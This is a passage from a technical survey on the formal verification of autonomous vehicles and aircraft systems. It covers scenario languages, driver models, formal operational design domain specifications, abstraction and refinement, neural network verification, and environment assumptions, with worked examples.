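An MDP with a state for every arrangement of cars, weather and road layout would be enormous. Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes and traffic, can cover such a range of situations in a short program. The programmer assigns probability distributions to features such as positions and colours, adds conditions that a scene must or should satisfy, and describes how the agents behave over time. *Scenic* (2020) gives a program of about 20 lines that describes bumper-to-bumper traffic and produces a different scene on each run. In its developers' experiments, training images generated with the language improved a car-detecting network more than earlier methods of producing artificial data did.

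Scenic programs have a formally defined meaning, so *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) treats them as precise environment models. Whether an analysis of such a model amounts to a proof depends on the method. In the two-car example from the first section, the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the minimum safe gap is 35 m. If a Scenic program chooses the gap uniformly at random between 34 and 54 m, the probability that the gap is too short is 1 in 20.

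- Sampling estimates the chance of a failure. Twenty samples have a 36% chance of missing the short gaps. If 1,000 samples contained no failure, the failure rate would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for gaps drawn from the program's distribution.
- Search methods steer the samples towards failures. They would probably find the short gaps quickly, but if they find nothing, they prove nothing.
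- Exhaustive methods treat the range as a set of constraints and cover every gap in it. Only these can prove that no failure exists, and they need equations or a finite model for everything the program describes, including the motion of the cars.

Scenic programs usually run in driving simulators such as CARLA, which are too complex for exhaustive analysis. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, presents the ranges in a program as values to sample or search. Seshia and colleagues count simulation-based search as formal verification when the property is formally specified, but they note that some call it "semi-formal". *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) describes how to use a Scenic program to select real data as well, by searching labelled recordings for scenes that match it.

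### Models of drivers

The car-following proof allowed the lead driver any behaviour within limits, so it needed no theory of how people think. Other models are designed to predict what a driver will do, from either what the driver wants or recorded behaviour.

Rational-choice models assume that a driver picks the action with the highest reward. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink tested such a model in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021). Its reward is a weighted sum of four terms: keeping a preferred speed, staying in the middle of a lane, staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this reward from behaviour by finding the weights that best explain a driver's recorded actions.

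The data were drone recordings of German motorways, with 5,581 changes to the lane on the left. The method failed to find weights for 2,302 of these. For each of the other 3,279, the researchers put the model in the driver's starting position and let it drive:

| What the model did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
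| Stayed in its lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

None of the real drivers crashed or left the road. The conditions also favoured the model, which was tested in the same scene its weights came from and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles. It planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of the crashes, so the results do not rule out better rational-choice models. Siebinga and colleagues did not measure how using the model would affect any particular controller. The model is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the real drivers' behaviour, because a verifier that used it for the other drivers would find crashes that no real driver caused and miss the manoeuvre that about 60% of the drivers made.

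In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues show how a learned model can change a verifier's result. They recorded over an hour of driving in a simulator, including periods when a phone app prompted the driver to answer a call or a text message. They sorted the recordings into 150 types of situation according to the road ahead and the driver's posture. For each type, they used the shares of recordings in which the driver kept to the lane, changed lane or left the road as probabilities in a Markov chain. The verifier then calculated the chance that the driver would leave the road during a series of bends.

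For each of the three reported drivers, the risk was higher when the driver was distracted. The worst-case risk also depended on how the model represented uncertainty. It was lowest when the verifier treated the estimates as exact, higher with likelihood-based sets, and highest with intervals. A safety limit between these values would be met under one model and violated under another.

At what Sadigh and colleagues call 95% confidence, the range for an estimate *p* runs from 0.95*p* to 1.05*p*. For the phone-reading driver above, this would be 0.0095 to 0.0105, however many seconds anyone had observed. The ranges are therefore not statistical guarantees like those Kueffner and colleagues provide. Sadigh and colleagues also do not compare the predicted risks with how often the drivers left the road.

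Regulators also use driver models when deciding whether automated cars may be sold. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a system to perform at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and it includes two models of such a driver. One is based on reaction time, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The automated system should avoid any crash that the model would have avoided, so an error in the model can change whether the system passes. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examine how realistic the models are and conclude that they need substantial improvement, partly because they do not properly reflect how urgent a situation is.

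### People who react to the system

A model of people may become inaccurate when the system changes its behaviour. If a car that used to keep 2 m away from pedestrians starts to pass at 1 m, the pedestrians will move differently, and recordings made before the change will no longer describe them.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, the sampling method described earlier for large networks. The car predicts a pedestrian's path and surrounds it with a tube wide enough to contain 90% of the recorded paths. It then plans a route that keeps a safe distance from the whole tube. A narrower tube lets the car drive closer, which changes how the pedestrian moves and so how wide the tube must be.

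Their method changes the tube in small steps and adds a margin for the pedestrian's reaction. Let *r* be the current radius of the tube, *q* the radius that the latest recordings require, and *κ* (less than 1) a limit on how much the required radius can change for each unit of change in the tube. When *q* is smaller than *r*, the new radius is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}$$

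For example, with *r* = 2 m, *q* = 0.8 m and *κ* = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 m. This shrinks the tube by 0.8 m, so the pedestrian's reaction can add at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 m to the 0.8 m in the recordings. The total is at most 1.2 m, which the new radius just covers.

In the experiment, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the car's prediction did not account for this reaction. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs after each change of plan.

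| How the car set the radius | Later radius | Paths inside the tube (target: 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | about 0.54 | Almost none |
| Recalibrated after each change, without a margin | – | Almost none at first, recovering later |
| Recalibrated after each change, with a margin | about 0.78 | At least 90% throughout |

If a path goes outside the tube, the safety guarantee no longer holds, though there is not necessarily a collision. In a second experiment, with drones, no method caused a collision. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, and their behaviour changed little when the system's behaviour changed.

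The guarantee requires a first radius that is already safe and a correct limit on how strongly people react. The simulated pedestrian followed a fixed equation, so such a limit existed. For real pedestrians, researchers would have to establish the limit from data, and one person who reacted more strongly than that would violate the assumption.

Related methods give weaker guarantees. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process settles. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which extends the margin method to groups of agents, notes that some earlier work proves only that the process settles, not that the predictions are reliable after each update. Another method guarantees only the long-run average error rate, so it could be wrong all day after an update and still meet its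 target over a year.

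## Stating the operating conditions formally

Every proof described so far holds only under certain conditions. The taxiing proofs apply to one simulated stretch of runway, and the car-following proof applies to a lead car that brakes within a limit. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which its engineers intend it to work. For an automated car, these usually include road types, speeds, weather and light. A verifier cannot use a prose description of these conditions, so somebody has to rewrite it as constraints on the model.

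### From a sentence to a formula

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts from attributes. An attribute is a named quantity with a set of possible values. "Road type" might be motorway, regional or rural, "pedestrian present" is true or false, and "speed" is a number. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of values:

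$$OD = \mathcal{D}_1 \times \mathcal{D}_2 \times \cdots \times \mathcal{D}_n$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of values that attribute *i* can take. A statement compares one attribute with a value, and a specification joins statements with "and" and "not". The ODD is the set of combinations of attribute values in the operational domain that satisfy the specification.

Shakeri illustrates this with a system that may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h:

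$$(\text{road type} = \text{motorway}) \wedge (\text{pedestrian} = \text{false}) \wedge (\text{speed} < 60\ \text{km/h})$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". Even this short translation changes the meaning slightly, because "up to 60" normally includes 60 but the formula excludes it.

To use such a formula in a proof, the modeller must also connect each attribute to something in the model. For example, the operating conditions for the two cars in the first section might be "The system follows another car on dry or wet motorways, in daylight, at up to 72 km/h." Suppose tests show that the following car can always brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

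| Phrase | Constraint | Where it enters the proof |
|---|---|---|
| "on motorways" | Road type = motorway | Throughout the run: the model needs no oncoming traffic |
| "dry or wet" | Follower brakes at 5 m/s² (dry) or 4 m/s² (wet) | As a parameter, fixed for each run |
| "in daylight" | Brightness above a chosen limit | As a limit on the inputs of the camera model |
| "at up to 72 km/h" | 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 20 m/s | As a limit on the starting state |

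On a wet road, the follower needs 20 + 400/8 = 70 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 60 m. If the lead car, also at 20 m/s, can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows from 35 m to 45 m. "Wet" affects the result only because somebody gave it a number. The condition "in daylight" has no effect because the follower in this model always knows the gap exactly. Daylight would matter only if the model included the camera.

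A condition that must hold throughout a run has to be written as a formula about time. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary language into temporal logic, lists the usual operators: "always", "eventually" and "until". One version, signal temporal logic, adds time limits to them. For example, "always (dry or wet)" rules out snow for the whole run. Without "always", the formula restricts only the starting state, so snow could begin a second later. Shakeri leaves such time-dependent statements to future work.

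An assumption about a whole run can hide failures, because the verifier discards every run that violates it. If the verifier assumes that the follower's speed always stays at or below 72 km/h, it discards the runs in which the system accelerates past 72 km/h and crashes. The system controls this speed, so the proof should assume the limit only at the start and show that the system keeps to it.

A similar mistake can let a run satisfy the property despite a collision inside the domain. Suppose the property is "if the conditions always hold, the cars never collide". A run with a collision after 5 seconds and snow after 10 seconds satisfies this property, because the conditions did not always hold. The property should instead rule out any collision that happens when the conditions have held since the start of the run.

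### Checking the description by machine

The standards body ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD standard on 3 April 2025. OpenODD defines machine-readable formats for ODDs, including tables and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. It also has rules for including and excluding conditions and can describe current conditions.

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, translate YAML descriptions into the input language of SMT solvers, which also serve to verify small networks. Their example is a parking assistant with this domain:

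$$(\text{length} > 12\ \text{m} \wedge \text{curve}) \wedge \neg\big((\text{puddle} \vee \text{snow}) \wedge (\text{on shoulder} \vee \text{partly in lane})\big)$$

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". For a curved, snow-covered parking lot 13 m long on the shoulder, the solver reports that the situation lies outside the domain. The solver can also check whether any situation satisfies the domain at all, which exposes contradictions. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against one domain with six variables and another with 1,000, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

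The solver cannot determine whether the formula matches what the engineers meant. An icy surface satisfies this formula because ice is not on the list of exclusions. A snow-covered surface also satisfies it, unless the snow is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of mistake, namely invalid or missing values in an ODD. It uses Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files, which gives every entry a type and, where needed, a permitted range. The researchers wrote a template for a whole car ODD and filled it in for a road in Sweden. Pkl rejected a speed limit of 31 because the template allowed at most 30. The template has no default for the side of the road on which cars drive, so the engineer has to choose one.

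Skoglund and colleagues judged their own method against eight criteria. They considered five fully met, including automatic validation and protection against accidental changes, and three partly met: readability for reviewers, management of safety requirements, and support for running tests. Pkl has no built-in version history, and a person still has to match its entries to the terms of the standard. In the published listing, the speed limit is a number without a unit, so the range check would accept 30 whether the engineer meant km/h or m/s.

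### Conditions do not determine behaviour

All three lead cars in the first section's table fit the description "dry motorway, daylight, up to 72 km/h", yet the safe gap ranged from 20 m to 60 m. A wet surface limits how hard a driver can brake, but not whether the driver brakes, cuts in or swerves. The verifier therefore needs both the ODD and a model of behaviour, such as the nondeterministic and probabilistic models in the previous section.

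Lists of conditions often mention traffic. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses a six-layer model from the German PEGASUS project, with one layer for moving objects. In its worked example, the road is a three-lane highway with lanes 3.6 m wide, it is raining at night, and the friction coefficient is 0.6. Another car cuts in, 1.5 seconds from a collision. The cut-in has to be entered as a separate parameter because the same road and weather are compatible with a cut-in at 4 seconds or with none.

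Shinde and colleagues focus mainly on the automated vehicle's own behaviour, which the ODD also does not specify. Their list, which they describe as illustrative, contains 21 things such a vehicle must be able to do, including changing lanes, turning left across oncoming traffic and docking at a depot. Combining one of these with a set of conditions gives a family of test scenarios with pass and fail criteria. In a proof, such requirements belong in the property, while the other car's cut-in belongs in the environment model.

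### What standards and aviation guidance require

ISO 34503, published in August 2023, is the main international standard for car ODDs. It sets requirements for the hierarchy of conditions and for the format of an ODD (ISO, 2023). It applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which a car drives itself under limited conditions. A level 5 car has an unlimited ODD. The standard does not cover basic test procedures for the conditions or requirements for monitoring them.

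BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* explains how to apply the ISO standard, with more examples and more detail on the grammar. It replaces a 2020 British specification that informed ISO's work. Shakeri objects that these documents classify the operational domain rather than the ODD, which belongs to one system and changes whenever that system gets a different sensor.

In aviation, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), asks for an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain (ODD) for each "AI/ML constituent". A constituent is a learned model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) similarly defines the ODD as the part of the operational domain in which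 a given layer of the design should function properly.

EASA's guidance also expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" but does not settle how to demonstrate such coverage, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise finds no further guidance for developers on defining the two domains, and proposes a language based on tables.

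The guidance is a concept paper, but EASA is basing its AI rulemaking on it. On 10 November 2025 the agency opened a public consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

### Deriving the domain from recordings

Experts may not know how all the conditions depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the ODD from recorded states. Each recorded state $x_i$ gives every other state a score $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at $x_i$ and falls towards 0 with distance. The program combines the scores:

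$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

For example, if two recorded states each give a state a score of 0.5, its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A state belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, so that a new state from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD. If engineers know that certain states do not belong, the program narrows the influence of nearby recorded states until those states score below the threshold.

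The method was tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose intended ODD was already known. The vertical part of the system had 622,110 recorded states and the horizontal part had 385,925. Over 99% of the test states it accepted were inside the known ODD. However, it accepted only 59% of the test states in the vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal ODD, because the recordings missed large parts of both.

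A common alternative is to draw the smallest convex set around the data, but this set also covers gaps in the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data, the convex set wrongly included 54.7% of the test points from that region. Their own method included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after they marked the region as outside.

The convex set is easier for a verifier to use, though, because its flat faces are linear inequalities that an exact solver accepts directly. The derived ODD is a smooth formula with a term for every recorded state, so a verifier would first have to enclose it in simpler shapes, such as boxes. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The ODD therefore includes any unsafe conditions in the recordings and omits safe conditions that nobody recorded.

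### Adding probabilities

An ODD does not normally specify how often each condition occurs, but these frequencies can change a test result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs.

Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured list of the things in the environment and their attributes. The modeller adds how often each value occurs and how the attributes depend on one another, and an algorithm works out the probabilities of the combinations. Suppose 30% of days are cold and it snows on 10% of days. If the two were independent, 7% of days would be both warm and snowy. Adding the rule that it never snows when it is warm forces all the snow into the cold days:

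| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 20% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% |

The overall frequencies of cold and snow stay the same. For looser dependencies, such as the one between temperature and time of day, the modeller draws a curve and sets how closely the values should follow it.

The example is a simplified automatic train. The model covers weather, tracks of three to seven sections, signals, roads that cross the line, stations and woods. It generates random scenes from these elements. Many of its probabilities are placeholders that treat all values as equally likely.

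Wiesbrock also gives formulas for the number of tests required. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1%, the true rate is probably half that, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction. About 3,130 random scenes are then enough. For a permitted rate of 0.01%, the number rises to about 315,000.

The method has been used only for exploration so far. In the railway research project AI-LOK, a rudimentary model supplied scenes for testing an object detector in simulators. Wiesbrock reports no detection rates and leaves the comparison with conventional testing to later work. Such a model supports statistical tests, and a verifier could also use its probabilities in a Markov model.

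### Combinations that never occur

Separate ranges for each attribute allow combinations that cannot happen. In the car-following example, suppose a lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s² on a dry road but only 6 m/s² on a wet one. At 20 m/s, the safe gap is 35 m when both cars are on a dry road and about 37 m when both are on a wet one. If the verifier stores the two cars' braking limits separately, it must also cover a follower on a wet road behind a lead car on a dry one, which requires 45 m. At a gap of 40 m, it would report a spurious counterexample. But on a road that is wet only in patches, this combination can occur, and excluding it would make the proof unsound.

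Stefani and colleagues remove combinations of input ranges only when they can show from physics that the combinations are impossible or harmless. They study VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing the height difference into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60 gives about 6.1 million combinations, before counting the previous advice. Many of these cannot lead to a collision. At the highest vertical speeds in the study, 3,200 feet per minute each, the height difference between two aircraft shrinks by 107 feet per second. Aircraft 1,500 feet apart in height then need 14 seconds to reach the same height, so this height difference is harmless when closest approach is 5 seconds away.

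Such constraints reduced the number of combinations by about 60%. Stefani and colleagues count a remaining combination as covered if at least one recorded test falls into it. They describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee. A network verifier could instead treat each combination as an input range and check every input in that range.

They would also allow engineers to leave out combinations that are merely very unlikely, if the certification authority agrees. Unlike leaving out impossible combinations, this makes the environment model an under-approximation of what can happen, so the proof does not cover the rare cases.

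### Conditions that nobody listed or that the system cannot sense

If a specification does not mention smoke, what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption allows the system to operate in any amount of it. But a verifier's model without a variable for smoke describes only clear air, so the proof covers less than the specification permits. Skoglund and colleagues take the restrictive approach, in which the ODD contains only what somebody has explicitly included. This is safer for conditions in the template, but it does not help with a condition missing from the template, because nobody can set a value for it. This is the problem of unknown variables from the first section, and no choice of formal language removes it.

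The system may be unable to detect even a listed condition. Shakeri points out that a car may have no smoke detector. It could then leave its ODD without detecting that it had, a problem that monitoring has to address. It is safer for the proof to cover every value of a condition that the system cannot sense. A follower that cannot tell a wet road from a dry one would have to keep the 37 m gap on both. Otherwise, someone else has to enforce the condition, such as an operator who takes the cars off the road when it snows.

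### Domains drawn to fit the proof

Narrowing the domain can turn a failed proof into a successful one. The cart-pole and quadrotor proofs succeeded only after the researchers reduced the starting ranges, and the taxiing study used a narrower range of noise. A contradictory ODD contains no situations, so every property is true of it. VeriODD's consistency check would detect an empty domain, but not one that is too small to be useful.

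Narrowing the operating conditions is reasonable if the system can keep to the new limit. Suppose the follower keeps a gap of 40 m on a dry road and the lead car, travelling at the same speed, may brake at 12 m/s². At 72 km/h the proof fails, because the safe gap is 43 m. At 68 km/h the safe gap is just under 40 m, so the proof succeeds. The car's software can enforce this lower speed limit.

The engineers could also make the proof succeed at 72 km/h by assuming that no lead car brakes harder than 8 m/s². The verifier would accept either change, but the follower cannot control how hard the lead car brakes.

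## Deciding which behaviours the model must keep

Even a dry motorway in daylight contains far more detail than a verifier can handle. The lead car has a colour, a load and four tyre pressures, and its driver can brake in infinitely many ways. A modeller has to leave most of this out. The rule is that a detail may go if every real violation within the operating conditions still appears in the model. Write *R* for the real runs that the operating conditions allow, *M* for the runs of the model and *Φ* for the property. The model must then satisfy

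$$\text{if some } r \in R \text{ violates } \Phi, \text{ then some } m \in M \text{ violates } \Phi$$

A proof that no run in *M* violates *Φ* therefore holds for *R* as well.

This is a weaker requirement than over-approximation, which keeps every real run. Suppose the lead car may brake at anything up to 8 m/s². A model in which it always brakes at exactly 8 m/s² leaves out nearly all real driving but still meets the requirement, because a lead car that brakes more gently is at least as far along the road at every moment. If the follower hits that car, it would also hit one that brakes at 8 m/s².

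For two cars, a short physical argument is enough to decide which behaviours the model must keep. In most systems nobody knows the real violations in advance, so modellers use a stricter condition that they can check one step at a time.

### Simulation relations

A model simulates a system if the modeller can pair their states so that three conditions hold:

1. Every starting state of the system has a partner among the model's starting states.
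2. If a system state violates the property, so do all its partners.
3. Whenever the system can move from *s* to *s*′, every partner of *s* can move to some partner of *s*′.

The pairing is called a simulation relation, and it lets the model reproduce any real run step by step. In the grid for the vehicle in its lane, for example, each position is paired with the cell that contains it, and the graph has a transition wherever the vehicle could move from one cell to another.

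Simulation is enough for safety properties, which state that nothing bad ever happens. A violation is a finite run that ends in a bad state. The model has a matching run, so it also reaches a bad state. Runs in the model that the real system cannot produce can only add spurious counterexamples.

Liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens, can hold in the model but fail in the system, because condition 3 concerns only the moves the system makes. For example, a model of a car at a junction might have two states, "waiting" and "across", and one transition from the first to the second. In this model the car always gets across. If a real car's planning software freezes, the car waits forever, but it makes no move, so condition 3 holds trivially and the model still simulates it. The modeller can fix this by adding a transition from "waiting" back to itself.

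A claim that something is possible can hold in the model but fail in reality, even without a freeze. For example, the car may always be able to reach the hard shoulder in the model only because the model includes a behaviour that cannot actually occur.

Over-approximation can also make a true liveness property unprovable, which is why it was impossible to prove from the grid of cells that the vehicle approaches the centre of its lane. One remedy is a fairness assumption, which excludes runs in which a transition is available infinitely often but never taken. The modeller must justify this assumption separately, here from the fact that the offset halves in every period.

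### Removing variables that cannot affect the property

The simplest reduction starts from the variables in the property. A program adds every variable that appears in their equations, repeats this step for the variables it has just added until it finds no new ones, and then deletes all other variables.

Suppose a detailed model of the two cars also includes the road surface, outside temperature, cabin temperature and headlights, but the property refers only to the gap between the cars.

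- The gap depends on the two speeds.
- Each speed depends on how hard that car brakes.
- Braking depends on the road surface.
- The road surface depends on the outside temperature, because water freezes.

Nothing on this list depends on the cabin temperature or the headlights, so the program removes both. The remaining variables behave exactly as before, as long as the deleted ones could never block a move. If the follower measured the gap with a camera, the program would keep the headlights, because they would affect the measurement and therefore the braking.

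The method finds only the dependencies that somebody wrote down. If cold weather weakens the brakes and no equation includes this effect, the program cannot find it.

In a neural network, almost every input influences every output at least slightly, so the method would keep all 1.8 million numbers in a camera image. To remove any of them, a modeller has to drop details that matter a little and allow for the resulting error. For example, the camera surrogates are trained to match the controller's actions rather than every pixel.

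### Starting coarse and refining

A modeller who does not know which details matter can start with a very coarse model and use the verifier's mistakes to find what is missing. Edmund Clarke and colleagues developed this procedure, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), for model checking.

The following emergency-brake program has six states. In service mode, which only a mechanic can start, the brakes are off. The property to verify is that the car never reaches "collision" from "cruising".

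| Real state | Possible next states | Group in the first model | Group after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Cruising, alert | Cruising | Cruising |
| Alert | Braking | Busy | Responding |
| Braking | Stopped | Busy | Responding |
| Stopped | Cruising | Stopped | Stopped |
| Service mode | Service mode, collision | Busy | Service mode |
| Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |

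Each group gets every transition that any of its members has, so the model simulates the program. The loop runs as follows.

1. In the first model, "busy" can lead to "collision", because service mode can. The verifier reports the run cruising → busy → collision.
2. The program replays this run on the real states. Cruising leads to alert, and alert leads only to braking. The run cannot continue to a collision, so the counterexample is spurious.
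3. The real run got as far as alert, but only service mode can cause the collision. The program therefore puts these two states in different groups.
4. In the refined model, no transition enters service mode from another group. The verifier proves the property.

The final model has five states instead of six because the distinction between alert and braking did not matter. If a fault could switch the car from alert to service mode, the refined model's counterexample would replay successfully, and the verifier would report a real violation.

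If the system has finitely many states, the loop always ends, because each refinement splits at least one group of states. In the worst case, it ends with the original system, and the time spent on the coarser versions it tried is wasted.

### Merging and splitting neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies the same loop to neural networks, merging neurons instead of states. It considers properties of the form "the output never exceeds *c*". Many other properties can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. The merged network must never give a lower output than the original.

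The program first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies, without changing what the network computes. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value either only raises the final output or only lowers it. The program can then merge copies in the same layer that share both the sign of their outgoing weights and the direction of their effect on the output. It adds up their outgoing weights. For each incoming weight, it takes the largest value if raising the neuron raises the output, and the smallest otherwise.

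Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two neurons:

$$N(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad N'(x) = 7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$$

For *x* between 20 and 21, the original network's output lies between 680 and 714, and the merged network's between 1,400 and 1,470. One neuron is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1,500. If the limit is 800, the verifier reports *x* = 20 as a counterexample, because the merged network returns 1,400. The original network returns 680, so the counterexample is spurious and the program has to split the neuron again. This restores the original network, so merging only made the verification take longer.

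The values entering the merged neurons must not be negative, and they never are when they come from another ReLU layer. In the network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), where *x* can be negative, merging would give 2 ReLU(*x*). At *x* = −1 this is 0, below the true output of 1, so a proof about the merged network might not hold for the original.

When a merged neuron represents many original neurons, the program must choose which one to split off. Elboher and colleagues run the original and merged networks on the spurious counterexample. For each original neuron, they multiply the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, then split off the neuron with the largest product. In their example, three neurons with values of 1, 4 and 2 share a merged neuron with a value of 4. Their scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron is split off.

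They tested the method on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with the exact verifier Marabou and a limit of 20 hours per question.

| | Marabou with merging | Marabou alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about two properties, solved out of 90 | 58 | 35 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| Robustness questions, solved out of 900 | 805 | 893 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

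Merging made the typical question much faster to answer but left 88 more robustness questions unsolved, probably because the loop is quick when a coarse network is enough and slow when it has to restore most of the neurons. The networks that settled the robustness questions had 104 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the originals. For the other properties the average was 385, more than in the originals, because of the initial copying. Merging as much as possible at the start worked better than stopping early to avoid spurious counterexamples.

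Cohen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of refinements by also changing the limit in the property. In their example, the merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original output. The original output therefore stays within its limit of 800 as long as the merged output doesn't exceed 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged output's true maximum is 1,470, so the proof succeeds without splitting the neuron.

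But 714 is an upper bound on the original output, so it already proves that the output stays below 800. The same is true of any successful proof that calculates the difference this way. If *L*′ is the lowest merged output, *U* the upper bound on the original and *c* the limit, the proof succeeds only if *L*′ ≤ *c* + (*L*′ − *U*), which means that *U* ≤ *c*. Cohen and colleagues report 2,674 finished questions, compared with 1,618 for the earlier method, although on one of the four sets of networks the number fell from 595 to 529. Some of the gain may come from the bounds on the original networks rather than from merging, because their main comparison does not test the bounds alone.

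Later methods use the particular input range to decide what to merge. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes how to merge neurons whose values are similar across the range, using interval arithmetic to look one layer ahead. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead uses gradual refinement to find which parts of an input are enough to determine the network's answer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines abstraction with proofs that another program can check.

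### Working backwards from the property

Both previous procedures begin with a model of the environment and simplify it. A modeller can also begin with the property and calculate what the environment must do for the property to hold. The least restrictive such requirement is called the weakest assumption.

In the two-car example, suppose the gap is 40 m. The follower needs 60 m to stop from 20 m/s. A lead car that brakes at *a* covers 400/(2*a*) = 200/*a* metres. The follower stops in time if

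$$60 - \frac{200}{a} \le 40, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{200}{a} \ge 20, \quad\text{so}\quad a \le 10\ \text{m/s}^2$$

At exactly 10 m/s², the cars come to rest with no space between them. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *ρ*, follower braking *b* and a gap *g* shorter than the follower's stopping distance, the same steps give

$$a \le \frac{v^2}{2\left(\rho v + \dfrac{v^2}{2b} - g\right)}$$

The earlier proof for a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² left a 5 m margin, but it did not show how much harder the lead car could brake. The weakest assumption gives that limit exactly, and engineers can compare it with the 12 m/s² that some real cars reach.

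The result is the weakest assumption only among those that set a single limit on braking. A lead car might slow from 20 to 10 m/s at 5 m/s², which takes 30 m, and then hit a stationary lorry and stop instantly. The crash breaks the 10 m/s² limit, yet the follower still stops 10 m behind the lead car. The weakest possible assumption would be that the lead car is never in the same place as the follower, but this restates the property, and a useful assumption has to refer to something engineers can measure.

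When the system does not exist yet, there may be no single weakest assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) studies how to find assumptions that make it possible to build a system. In its example, a device must eventually grant every request, but it may not grant anything immediately after a "cancel" signal or another grant. If the environment cancels at every step, no device can meet both requirements.

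Assuming that the environment never cancels would solve the problem, but a device could then ignore the cancel signal. It is enough to assume that after each request there is some later step at which the environment does not cancel. A still weaker version drops this requirement once the device has granted the request. Chatterjee and colleagues find infinitely many adequate assumptions between two of their candidates, and conclude that "weakest" and "desirable" are hard to define. Their program computes assumptions in two stages. It first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible, then adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is NP-hard, so the program instead finds a set that stops being sufficient if any one condition is removed.

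### What a camera network has to get right

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses weakest assumptions to avoid modelling a camera. The system in the paper steers a taxiing aircraft with TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

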